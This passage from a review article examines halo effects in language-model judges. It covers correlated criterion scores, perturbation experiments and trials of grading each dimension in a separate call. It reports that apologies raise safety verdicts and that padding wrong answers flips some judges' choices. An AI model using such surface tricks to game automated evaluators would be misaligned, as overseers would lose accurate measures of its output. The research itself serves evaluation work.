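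Even a careful judge's verdicts would have some unexplained variation, because the prompt asked the judge to decide how much each criterion mattered for each task. Suppose answer A is more correct and answer B has better style. The judge might reasonably prefer A if the user wants tax advice and B if the user wants a birthday poem. The criterion scores are the same in both cases but the verdicts are opposite, so a regression with one set of weights can't predict both.

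Technical failures also affected the scores. When the software could not find a score in the judge's reply, it recorded a tie. This happened for 0.06 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's scores, 8 to 40 per cent of DeepSeek's, depending on the run, and a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety scores. These failures are probably too few to account for an unexplained share of 90 per cent, but they make the weaker judges look more erratic than they were.

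When Feuer and colleagues turned the judgments into Elo-style ratings of the models, the criteria explained 99.8 per cent of the variation, leaving almost none unexplained. They object that the ratings hide how uncertain the judgments are. The same objection applies to the near-perfect correlation between style and overall scores in the 2024 study, because a ranking of models can look orderly even when the judge's individual verdicts are inconsistent.

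In a further check, the judges scored correctness, conciseness and style separately. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that joint grading did not cause the problems they found. But the ranking could stay the same even if separate grading had removed a halo effect, because the strong models would still score higher than the weak ones.

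### CorrGap across ten models

Li and Chaturvedi avoid the problem of whole-model averages by comparing scores for individual texts with human reference scores. Their measure, CorrGap, is the difference in a judge's accuracy between texts whose dimensions agree and texts whose dimensions disagree. They applied it to four kinds of text and three grading methods: the judge gives a score directly, the judge writes an analysis before the score, or a grader and a critic debate the score. The judge always scored one dimension at a time.

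Seven models used all three methods. GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini and M-Prometheus, a model trained specially for grading, used only the second. Across these 24 combinations of model and method, the average gap over the four tasks ranged from 11.9 to 21.7 points, where 100 points is a correlation of 1.

CorrGap ignores the direction of the difference, so chance alone would make its average positive. A rough calculation from the dataset sizes suggests that a judge with no halo would average about 5 to 7 points. All 24 combinations were well above that.

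Of the 432 significance tests across the four tasks' 18 dimensions, 276 were significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance would produce about 22, or perhaps more, since the test seems to give too many false positives. In every significant case, the judge was less accurate on the texts whose dimensions disagreed, as expected from a halo effect.

| Task | Texts | Range of average gaps | Significant tests |
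|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1,600 | 12.7–30.0 | 94 of 96 |
| Stories | 1,056 | 5.8–18.7 | 92 of 144 |
| Replies in a conversation | 360 | 9.0–18.6 | 49 of 96 |
| Review summaries | 140 | 11.3–28.7 | 41 of 96 |

The effect was most consistent for news summaries. All four dimensions (relevance, factual consistency, coherence and fluency) were significant for 22 of the 24 combinations, and three were significant for the remaining two. Results for the other tasks were mixed, and in four cases no dimension was significant for a judge. Three of those cases involved review summaries, where the gaps were often large but the dataset was too small to distinguish them reliably from chance.

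Averages for individual dimensions are available for three of the larger models, which wrote an analysis before scoring. The gap was largest for the fluency of news summaries, at 34.2. A gap that size could mean, for example, that a judge's correlation with human fluency scores drops from 0.50 to 0.16 when the summary's other qualities don't match its fluency. The gap was 32.6 for the relevance of review summaries and 31.8 for the coherence of news summaries. It was only 5 or 6 for the relevance, coherence and empathy of stories, and 1.5 for how engaging a conversational reply was.

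Fluency had the largest gap, which is surprising because human essay markers showed the least halo in their scores for spelling and punctuation, presumably because a marker can point to the mistakes. A language model should find grammatical errors at least as easily. The gap for the factual consistency of news summaries was smaller, at 20.5, so in this task the halo effect seems to have affected the judges' scores for fluency more than their scores for accuracy. The judges seem to have marked down good prose for other faults, although a large gap could also mean that they marked up bad prose for other merits.

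Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Each cell below gives the smaller model's average gap first and the larger model's second.

| Models | Direct score | Analysis first | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 14.2, 15.5 | 16.6, 18.3 | 11.9, 17.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 17.8, 18.3 | 16.8, 16.1 | 16.1, 13.5 |
| Qwen3 14B and 32B | 20.3, 16.7 | 18.7, 16.4 | 19.1, 16.2 |
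| GPT-5.4 nano and mini | not tested | 15.7, 15.0 | not tested |

The larger Llama model had a larger gap than the smaller one with every method, while the reverse was true for the Qwen models. None of the ten was a leading model of its time, so the survey can't show whether the strongest judges have smaller gaps.

A judge can have a small gap and still agree poorly with people. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest average gap when it used debate, but its agreement with people was nearly the weakest, at 0.21. A judge that gave random scores would have a gap close to zero, because it would be equally inaccurate on every text. GPT-5.4 mini is a better example to follow, because its gap of 15.0 was among the lower ones and its agreement with people, 0.43, was the highest in the survey.

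The gap also varied with the quality of the text, but not in a consistent direction. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote an analysis first, its gap for news summaries was 32.2 among good texts and 10.6 among poor ones. For conversational replies, the pattern tended to reverse. Qwen3 32B, for example, had a gap of 8.7 among good replies and 28.1 among poor ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a gap measured on one model's answers will apply to the answers of a much better or worse model.

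### Twelve judges and the trained raters

These findings do not show whether language models are worse than people. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli set out to test that by comparing their residual halo, the correlation between a grader's scores that a statistical model leaves unexplained. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

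Twelve language models graded 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model graded every essay three times, scoring all five official competencies in a single call each time. Replies were limited to 100 tokens, too few for the model to reason at length before scoring.

| Judge | Residual halo | Correlation with the human total |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | .49 | .50 |
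| Llama 3.3 70B | .38 | .50 |
| Nova Pro | .38 | .51 |
| Qwen3 32B | .38 | .49 |
| Nova Lite | .25 | .47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .22 | .55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .22 | .56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .20 | .53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .19 | .52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .16 | .53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .15 | .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .15 | .51 |

The mean residual halo was .264. Nova 2 Lite's residual halo was more than three times Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the two judges agreed with the human totals almost equally well. As with the invented judge, overall agreement did not show the difference in halo.

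The Brazilian essays had no suitable human raters for comparison. Their human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked what. These scores had a residual halo of .48, higher than that of eleven of the twelve judges. Differences in strictness between the markers could account for some of this halo.

The pre-registered test therefore took its human baseline from two sets of English school essays, set 7 and set 8, which trained raters had scored on several traits. The raters' scores showed almost no residual halo in set 7 (.00 to .07) and .26 in set 8, with an average of .148 across both sets. The test required the judges' mean to exceed this average by more than .10, and it was .116 higher.

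This was a very narrow pass, and it depended on averaging two quite different groups of people. The judges were no worse when compared with the raters of set 8 alone. The comparison was also between Portuguese essays scored on five competencies and English essays scored on other traits, and the statistical model may have removed real differences in quality more completely from one than from the other.

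After a reviewer raised this problem, Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the trained raters. Only eleven judges took part because the provider had since withdrawn Claude Sonnet 4. This time the trained raters had higher residual halo than the judges.

| Comparison | Two trained raters | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .36 and .47 | .07 to .36, median .19 |
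| Set 8 | .53 and .59 | .27 to .58, median .37 |

On set 7, no model had a higher figure than either rater. On set 8, Nova Pro and Qwen3 32B fell between the two raters, and the other nine models were below both.

Sunkavalli calls the question of whether models have less of a halo than people unresolved, mainly because residual halo depends heavily on which graders are included in the calculation. Adding the models raised the figures for the same human raters.

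The second comparison probably favours the models, because they outnumbered the people by eleven to two and any halo they shared would count as essay quality. A fairer test might estimate each essay's quality from the scores of graders who were not part of the comparison.

Another problem is that Sunkavalli commissioned the check after seeing that the first result had gone against the models. He acknowledges that he might not have looked again if the result had clearly favoured them, and therefore recommends a new, preregistered study that uses the same essays for people and models. Simple correlations between the scores don't settle the question either, because the ranges overlap. They were .48 to .79 for the judges on the Brazilian essays and .54 to .74 for the trained raters on the English ones.

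### Asking for one score and getting another

In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) used 140 essays by learners of English, nearly all of them Asian, that 80 trained raters had scored overall and on ten separate aspects. The researchers combined the scores of the 12 raters who were consistent on every aspect into reference scores. Three language models then scored the essays, with a separate prompt for each aspect and another for overall quality.

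The table shows how well each grader's scores matched the reference scores for three of the aspects. In each cell, the first figure is for a prompt about that aspect and the second for a prompt about overall quality. The last row is for a single human rater, chosen at random for each essay.

| Grader | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85, 0.93 | 0.81, 0.92 | 0.34, 0.91 |
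| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.46, 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.55, 0.72 |
| One human rater | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.75 |

GPT-4.1 predicted all three aspects (willingness to communicate, complexity and logicality) better when the prompt asked it to score something else. The human rater also did, by a small margin. Qwen and Llama did so only for willingness to communicate. Llama was clearly better at predicting complexity and logicality when it scored them directly.

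Bannò and colleagues suggest that this reflects a mixture of real correlation and halo. The reference scores explain most of the pattern. In them, overall quality correlated with the three aspects at 0.976 to 0.993, so anyone who judged overall quality well was bound to do well on each aspect too. GPT-4.1's overall scores correlated with the reference scores for overall quality at 0.936. Multiplying that by 0.976 gives 0.91, which matches the correlation between GPT-4.1's overall scores and the reference scores for willingness to communicate.

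A correlation of 0.976 between an essay's overall quality and its writer's willingness to communicate is suspiciously high. The raters were told to score the whole essay first and the aspects afterwards, which can increase a halo effect. Averaging the 12 raters' scores would have cancelled much of their individual error but not a shared halo effect. So the model's overall score may have matched the reference scores for willingness partly because the raters' general impressions had influenced those scores.

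This changes how to interpret GPT-4.1's poor result of 0.34 when it scored willingness directly. If its general impression of the essay had determined that score, the result should have been close to 0.91. The published correlations imply that its willingness scores correlated at no more than about 0.54 with overall quality in the reference scores. GPT-4.1 therefore scored willingness fairly separately from overall quality, which lowered its agreement with the raters.

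GPT-4.1's scores for willingness to communicate could still have been wrong. Bannò and colleagues also tested whether graders could identify the aspects on which an essay was unusually weak or strong compared with its own average. They scored this out of 100, penalizing false alarms more than misses, and guessing would get about 12. GPT-4.1 got only 16 for spotting weak willingness to communicate, against 33 for a single human rater. It may have misunderstood the criterion, though here too the answers counted as correct came from the raters' own scores.

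Across the ten aspects, GPT-4.1 averaged 34 for weaknesses and 32 for strengths, and a single human rater averaged 31 and 35. A grader with a total halo would give every aspect the same relative score and do no better than guessing, so the scores from both people and models seem to reflect something about the separate aspects. The advantage over guessing is smaller than it looks, because the study reports the result for whichever cut-off worked best on each aspect.

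### What the patterns can settle

Comparing judges with one another gives the clearest evidence that judges themselves add or remove correlation. All twelve judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* graded the same Brazilian essays with the same criteria, so the real correlation between the competencies was the same for all of them and can't explain why Nova 2 Lite had a residual halo of .49 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of .15. A stronger halo in Nova 2 Lite is the obvious explanation, and scoring the competencies in separate calls roughly halved the residual halo among the cheaper models. But uneven severity and random errors could also explain some of the difference.

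If GPT-4o's correctness and style scores correlate at 0.81 on single answers, they share about two-thirds of their variation. A developer who averages them will count much of the same information twice, whether the correlation comes from the answers or from the judge.

The cause matters to someone who wants to fix the judge, but correlations can't identify it. Researchers need experiments that change one feature of an answer at a time.

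## Experiments that change one feature of an answer and watch the other scores

LLM judges sometimes change their scores for qualities that an edit did not affect. In the clearest case, from 2024, GPT-3.5 sharply lowered its grammar scores for texts that contained a false statement but no grammatical mistakes. In most later experiments, the judge gives only a single verdict. These experiments show that an apology, extra length or an emotional tone can change which answer a judge prefers, but they usually don't show whether the judge also considered that answer more correct.

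### How the experiments work

These experiments are easier to run on a language model than on people. A model keeps no memory between separate calls, so the same judge can grade both versions of an answer. Researchers can also measure how much of a change is due to chance by sending the same prompt twice, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) did with every original prompt in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* For example, if a new tone changes 30 verdicts in 100 and repeating the original prompt changes 4, the tone accounts for about 26.

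The judge may score each version of an answer on every dimension, compare an answer with its altered copy, or choose between two different answers before and after a change to one of them. Only separate scores for each dimension can show directly that a change in one quality affected the score for another, because a choice between answers may simply reflect a preference for the altered feature.

When a judge chooses between two answers, detecting a bias also depends on which one the researchers alter. For example, if a judge dislikes cheerful answers, making the worse answer cheerful won't change the verdict, because the judge already prefers the other one. Lukassen and colleagues therefore applied each tone to both answers in turn.

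The main risk, as with an editor's rewrite, is that the alteration also changes the content. A language model told to make the paracetamol reply warmer might add that there is nothing to worry about. This would make a dangerous reply more dangerous, and a judge would be right to lower its safety score.

Careful instructions don't remove the risk that a rewrite meant to change only the tone will also change the content. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) instructs a model to rewrite text in a "positive and confident tone" without changing the facts, but allows it to add adverbs. An adverb can strengthen a claim, as when "this dose is safe" becomes "this dose is certainly safe." Adding a fixed sentence instead leaves the original words unchanged, but that sentence may make a claim of its own.

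### False statements and grammar scores

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experiment of this kind in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG stands for natural language generation). They started from 1,000 good texts: summaries of news and conversations, paraphrases, and descriptions of tables. They made 18 altered copies of each text, each with one kind of fault, such as spelling mistakes, swapped sentences or an invented detail. GPT-4 wrote the copies for 14 kinds of fault from handwritten examples, and simple rules produced the other four.

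The judges scored every text from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, which Hu and colleagues arranged as a tree. Overall quality is at the top, with readability and adequacy below it. Adequacy is how well the content matches what the task requires from the source. Readability includes dimensions such as grammar and coherence, and adequacy includes faithfulness to the source. A fault should lower the scores for its own dimension and the broader ones above it, and leave the rest unchanged.

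One of the texts summarises a conversation in which Josh wants to buy a tablet and Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple. In one altered copy, words such as "know" and "other" are misspelt. In another, Brian calls Apple the best brand and warns Josh against Samsung, which contradicts the conversation but is good English. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell for these two kinds of fault across all the texts. An asterisk marks a drop that the fault should have caused.

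| Dimension | Spelling mistakes | Conflicting fact |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 3.65* | 2.78 |
| Fluency | 3.27* | 2.80 |
| Coherence | 1.16 | 2.91 |
| Simplicity | 1.30 | 2.54 |
| No contradiction of the source | 1.22 | 3.68* |
| Faithfulness to the source | 0.69 | 3.49* |
| Overall quality | 1.70* | 3.09* |

The original texts scored close to 5 on every dimension, so a conflicting fact lowered the grammar score to just over 2. The prompt's definition of grammaticality included an instruction to ignore content and meaning. The model scored each dimension in a separate call, so it could not have copied a low score it had just given for contradictions.

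The effect was weaker in the other direction but still clear. Spelling mistakes lowered the score for not contradicting the source by 1.22 points, a third of the drop in the grammar score, though a misspelling such as "kno" doesn't contradict anything in the conversation. The drop in the simplicity score is easier to defend, since that score is meant to measure whether people with weak English could understand the text, and misspellings might confuse them.

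These results may help explain the surprisingly large CorrGap for fluency in Li and Chaturvedi's survey. A judge that lowers its fluency score because of a false statement would produce such a gap.

Some faults had little effect on unrelated scores. Adding details that the source did not support lowered the score for avoiding invented details by 2.17 points but the grammar score by only 0.41. It also lowered the overall quality score by only 0.39 points, while a conflicting fact lowered it by 3.09. The faults that lowered the overall score most therefore tended to lower unrelated scores most, as the general impression account predicts.

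Inadequate discrimination explains the results less well. It fits the finding that spelling mistakes lowered coherence scores more than faithfulness scores, since coherence is in the same branch of the tree as grammar. But if GPT-3.5 had misunderstood the criteria, more detailed definitions should have helped, and even with them, scores still shifted on criteria the edits didn't target. The models' scores also changed in response to bad grammar and contradictions when the prompt contained no criterion. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models have a default way of grading that they apply regardless of what the prompt asks for.

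Hu and colleagues recruited 40 annotators to check that the alterations had only their intended effects. For each dimension, the annotators saw the original and altered texts side by side and judged which was better or whether they were equally good. When they were given detailed definitions, their most common answer matched the researchers' expectation for 94.4 per cent of the combinations of fault and dimension. This supports the claim that a conflicting fact does not affect grammar, but the annotators saw altered versions of only four texts, so the check could have missed bad rewrites of the other 996.

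The check also doesn't show that people are less prone to the halo effect than models, because the annotators saw both versions and could tell exactly what had changed, while the models scored one text at a time. Taking the most common of 16 judgements would also hide a halo effect in a minority of annotators.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing the intended faults but worse at leaving the other scores alone. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specially for grading, did worst on both. All three models are now old, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current judges. But developers often choose judges by their overall agreement with people, so it is still a useful warning that a better judge could have a larger halo.

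### Do good features raise scores too?

All 18 alterations made a good text worse, so the experiment could show only the pharmacist's kind of halo, in which an error lowers the writing score of a well-written answer. It could not show whether good writing raises the correctness score of a wrong answer, the more dangerous halo in the paracetamol example.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested how negative and positive changes to answers affected the scores given by seven judges. Negative changes lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.35 to 0.58 standard deviations, while positive ones, such as extra length or an appeal to authority, barely affected them. The result was the same when strict instructions lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5, which left more room for scores to rise. The other judges showed the same imbalance.

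If scores for separate dimensions behave in the same way, LLM judges will mark down good prose because of an error more often than they will overlook an error because the prose is good. This imbalance may be partly reasonable, because a negative change can actually make an answer worse, while extra length may add nothing that deserves a higher score.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, which kept the answer the same and changed the criterion to its opposite. The researchers expected the judge to reverse its verdict. In a sample of 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, Gemma did so in only 16.8 per cent of the pairs and Llama in 32.2 per cent. A judge would behave this way if it passed any answer it found good in general, whatever the criterion.

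But keeping the same verdict when a criterion is reversed can also be correct. An answer that doesn't mention doctors would fail both "advises the user to see a doctor" and "advises the user not to see a doctor". Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria, and a model that small could easily produce pairs like this. The low percentages are therefore weaker evidence of a general impression than they appear.

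### Apologies and friendly offers in safety judgements

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether superficial features affect judgements of safety. They collected 4,606 answers to requests involving misinformation, self-harm and other risks, and made copies of each with one addition: an apology at the start, a made-up source, a friendly closing offer of more help, or extra length. Eleven judges compared each altered copy with the original and chose the safer one or declared a tie. The researchers considered a tie the right verdict every time.

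In a second test, the judges compared answers from two models before and after the researchers altered all the answers from one of them. This is closer to how developers use judges.

The first two columns of figures below show how much more often a judge chose the altered copy as safer than it chose the original. A score of 100 means the judge always chose the copy, and −100 means it always chose the original. The last two columns show the change in a model's win rate, in percentage points, after the addition to its answers.

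| Addition | Against its own copy: median judge | Against its own copy: range | Against another model: median judge | Against another model: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 48 | −49 to 97 | 6 | −8 to 15 |
| Made-up source | −7 | −48 to 2 | −5 | −8 to 0 |
| Extra length | −5 | −25 to 8 | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Friendly closing offer | 0 | −17 to 10 | 0 | −1 to 2 |

Starting an answer with an apology moved preferences by up to 98 per cent, according to the paper's summary. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, almost always chose the copy with the apology, even though the rest of the answer was the same. When it compared answers from two different models, the apology raised the win rate by 15 points. An addition has much more influence when nothing else separates the two answers, so the 98 per cent figure greatly overstates the effect in ordinary use. A shift of 15 points could still change which of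 two similar models looks safer.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant named the friendly closing offer "halo" because a good impression of an answer's manner might spread to its safety. The offer moved eight of the eleven judges by less than 10 points, and two of the other three preferred the version without it. It made almost no difference when answers were compared with another model's. This is some evidence against a halo from friendliness, but one stock closing sentence may be too little to create a good impression.

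A learned association could explain the apology result better. Models usually apologize when they refuse unsafe requests, so apologies often appear with safe answers in the texts that judges learn from. A judge may therefore have learned to treat an apology as a sign of safety. The friendly offer often follows a refusal too, but it is a weaker sign because a chatbot may end almost any answer that way.

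A judge that has linked apologies with refusals should raise only the safety score of an answer that apologises, whether or not it has a good opinion of the answer overall. This would still be an error, but it differs from the effect of a favourable general impression, which should raise the scores for fluency and correctness too. The strength and even the direction of the link can depend on a model's training, which might be why the judge Command R preferred the version without the apology.

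The judges scored only safety, so the experiment can't settle the question. A follow-up could also have them score fluency, or use an apology unrelated to refusing, such as one for a long reply. If that apology made an answer seem just as safe, a learned link between apologies and refusals would be a poor explanation.

Adding a made-up source can change the content of an answer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant expected judges to favour the answer with the source, because safe answers about misinformation often cite sources, but most judges slightly preferred the answer without it. They may have been right, because a fake reference makes a conspiracy theory more misleading, so a tie was not necessarily the correct verdict.

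In September 2026, Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested eight automatic safety judges using additions that affected only the tone of a reply. The average addition changed at most about 2 per cent of any judge's correct verdicts.

### Polished and lengthened wrong answers

Researchers can use questions with known answers to check whether presentation leads a judge to choose a wrong answer. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,092 questions from medicine, law, mathematics and other fields. Each question had a correct answer and a similar one with one planted mistake, such as an invented fact, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing condition. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers and the altered versions.

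One alteration made both answers more formal and authoritative without changing their facts. The other roughly doubled the length of only the wrong answer. Seven judges chose which answer was better in each version.

| Judge | Same verdict after polishing both | Same verdict after lengthening the wrong answer | Right both before and after lengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.1% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
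| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.3% | 87.8% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.4% | 84.1% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 66.7% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.1% | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.6% | 58.6% | 51.0% |

The high figures for polishing are not evidence that judges ignore style. The invented judge, which reports correctness as 0.7c + 0.3f, would keep every verdict if an editor improved the fluency of both answers by the same amount, because their reported correctness would rise equally. Its halo would show only if the editor polished one answer alone. If the two answers were equally fluent and differed by 0.5 in true correctness, raising the less correct one's fluency by 1.2 would make it win.

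Lengthening only the wrong answer is a better test, and it had a large effect on some judges but not others. GPT-4o changed its verdict on a third of the questions. It had chosen correctly in about nine out of ten of the original pairs, so most of these changes must have been from the right answer to the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed only 5.9 per cent of its verdicts.

Like the crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's experiment, the weaker judges seem to have favoured length over correctness. But Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately, while these judges gave one verdict on which answer was more accurate, complete and reliable. GPT-4o may have noticed the mistake but still chosen the longer answer as more complete. The padding may also have added some useful detail, since the automatic check covered only its length. Asking each judge whether the wrong answer was correct, before and after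 lengthening it, would distinguish a halo effect from a preference for detail.

Elaborate wrong answers can also mislead more recent models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) used RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs that differ in small points of content and come in several styles. GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text. They lost between 12.9 and 33.1 points. These results have the same limitation, because the judges again gave a single preference.

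Comparing models with people can help show whether such a preference is a mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and LLM judges on pairs of answers in which one answer had more of a feature such as length, lists, technical jargon or vagueness. The models chose the answer with more structure 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier one 60.1 per cent of the time. Their choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The models were therefore not just reproducing ordinary readers' tastes, though people's preferences don't measure correctness either.

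### Warmth and tone

Few experiments test whether an LLM judge gives a warm or polite answer a higher correctness score. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only an answer's warmth or politeness and compared separate correctness scores. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) varied the politeness of the instructions to the judge but left the texts it graded unchanged.

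The closest evidence concerns emotional tone. One test in CALM, a benchmark introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), has a model rewrite answers to sound emotional. Lukassen and colleagues used 150 of its mathematics and science questions. Each had two answers that were meant to be equally correct, but one was clearer and better organised. In the rewritten versions, one of the two answers sounded cheerful, sad, angry or fearful.

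The study tested eight decision models and seven LLM judges. Five of the LLM judges were from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of all the biases in the study, emotional tone affected the decision models most. A typical decision model chose the clearer answer 99 per cent of the time, but only 42 per cent of the time once that answer was given an emotional tone. The 2026 LLM judges were less biased overall, but both kinds of judge tended to make errors on the same prompts.

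Tone clearly influences the decision models' choices a great deal, but this is not necessarily a halo effect. Both answers were correct, and the models were choosing which was better overall. Someone who wants help with algebra could reasonably prefer a calm explanation to a fearful one, even if the calm one were slightly less clear. To find a halo effect, the researchers would have to ask the models whether the fearful answer was correct and see whether its tone made them more likely to say no.

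The experiment is also weak evidence about warmth. Three of the four tones were unpleasant, and a judge could mark down angry answers without giving kind ones extra credit. The fourth tone was cheerful, which is not the same as being sympathetic to a person with toothache.

### A general test outside grading

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases known from human psychology, including the halo effect. The tests used 200 decisions that a manager might face. In the halo test, a model read a description of an asset and rated one of its attributes on a seven-point scale. Another version of the prompt added praise or criticism of a different attribute, which was meant to be independent of the one being rated.

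The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the extra information did not change the rating. A positive score means the rating rose after praise or fell after criticism. For example, if praise raises a rating from 4 to 6, the score is the difference divided by the higher rating, or 0.33. The average over the 20 models was 0.34, the sixth highest of the 30 biases. Every model had a positive score, from 0.14 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.53 for WizardLM-2 8x22B, while choosing at random gave −0.02.

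The low score for Llama 3.2 1B probably doesn't reflect better judgement, because it was the smallest Llama model in the study and failed to choose an answer in a third of all the tests. Larger models were not reliably less biased, since Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.40 and the much smaller Gemma 2 27B scored 0.15.

These results show that models generalise from one attribute to another, but some of that may be sensible. A manager who hears that a supplier always delivers on time might reasonably expect its products to be good too, unless the manager has better evidence about them. GPT-4o filled in the details of each scenario, and Malberg and colleagues checked only ten of the halo tests by hand, so some pairs of attributes may not have been independent.

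The situation is most like that of a judge who doesn't know the paracetamol limit and has to guess from the rest of the reply. When grammar is being judged, everything needed is in the text, so GPT-3.5's low grammar scores for well-written false statements are stronger evidence of a halo in grading, even though they come from fewer and older models.

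## Trials of grading one dimension at a time

Designers of grading systems often have each dimension graded separately to prevent a halo effect, which for an LLM judge means one call per dimension. In a trial on essays, separate calls halved the unexplained correlation between scores. Two other trials found that separate calls brought little or no gain in agreement with people, and in one of them, separate calls reduced agreement when judges also wrote rationales.

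### The argument for separate calls

A language model writes its reply one word-piece at a time, and everything it has already written influences what comes next. Suppose a judge grades the paracetamol reply on four dimensions in one call and begins by giving fluency a 4. When it then scores correctness, that 4 and any praise in its rationale are part of the text it is working from. If the judge grades correctness in a separate call, no earlier score or rationale is present to pull the new score towards it.

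The idea of grading one dimension at a time comes from work with human raters. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, reported that ratings of different qualities of computer-written text were easier to tell apart when people rated each quality separately. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, gave early evidence that when a language model scored several qualities in one reply, the earlier scores anchored the later ones. The models they tested are now old.

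A newer experiment supports part of the argument. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a randomly chosen score between 0 and 3.99 for the previous attempt. This information lowered the average score by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Seven of the eight models showed a clear drop, though for some it was tiny. In a test on one model and one task, a warning to disregard the information did not reduce the effect.

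The old score in this experiment was supposedly an overall verdict on an earlier attempt, whereas the argument for separate calls is about a score for another dimension of the same answer. A judge's own fluency score may therefore affect its correctness score more or less than the old score affected the new one. The prompts with an old score also gave the attempt number, which may account for part of the drop.

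Separate calls also remove only one source of halo. The judge still reads the whole answer each time, and a dangerous dose or a smooth style can influence any score. GPT-3.5 marked down the grammar of false statements even though it scored grammar in a separate call. The ten models in Li and Chaturvedi's main survey graded one dimension at a time and still did worse on answers whose quality differed across dimensions.

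Grading dimensions in separate calls rather than together could make a halo worse if the halo comes from judges failing to distinguish between criteria. A judge that sees both "relevance" and "coherence" can tell that a complaint about disjointed prose belongs under coherence, while a judge that sees only "relevance" might count it against relevance.

### Less correlation between essay scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the six cheapest judges graded 125 of the Brazilian essays on the five competencies, using a separate call for each competency. Their median residual halo, the correlation between scores that a statistical model leaves unexplained, was .16, compared with .31 when the same judges graded the same essays in joint calls. Separate calls reduced residual halo for five of the six judges.

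The model could not write rationales in the joint calls, so only the earlier scores could have anchored the later ones. The result fits the anchoring argument well. But the trial was an exploratory addition to a preregistered study, and the published results do not show whether the separate scores were more accurate.

Part of the reduction might also come from random variation, since these judges can give the same essay different scores each time they grade it. In a joint call, this variation may raise or lower all five scores together, which makes them correlate. Separate calls would make the variation in each score independent, so residual halo could fall even if the judge's opinion of the essay still influenced every score as much as before.

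### Little change on discordant answers

Li and Chaturvedi compared separate and joint grading for three models on the four kinds of text in their study. In both, the judge wrote an analysis before scoring. The table shows the average CorrGap, which is how much less accurate a judge is on texts whose ratings differ across dimensions, and the average correlation with human scores.

| Model | CorrGap, separate | CorrGap, joint | Agreement with people, separate | Agreement with people, joint |
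|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3 | 18.9 | 0.415 | 0.414 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.1 | 15.2 | 0.404 | 0.396 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 20.5 | 0.407 | 0.409 |

Only Qwen clearly benefited from separate grading. Its gap was smaller on all four kinds of text, falling from 17.2 to 10.1 for conversational replies. Llama's average hardly changed, and Gemma's was slightly better with joint grading, mainly because of the two kinds of summary. Differences this small could easily be chance.

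Even for Qwen, most of the gap remained with separate calls. By the rough calculation used for the main survey, a judge with no halo would average a gap of about 5 to 7 points, and all three models stayed far above that. So most of these judges' loss of accuracy on discordant answers does not depend on seeing the other dimensions' scores.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B were also among the six essay judges. Residual halo fell for five of the six, so it must have fallen for at least one of Llama and Qwen3. The choice of models therefore can't fully explain why the essay trial looks so much more favourable.

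### A loss when judges give reasons

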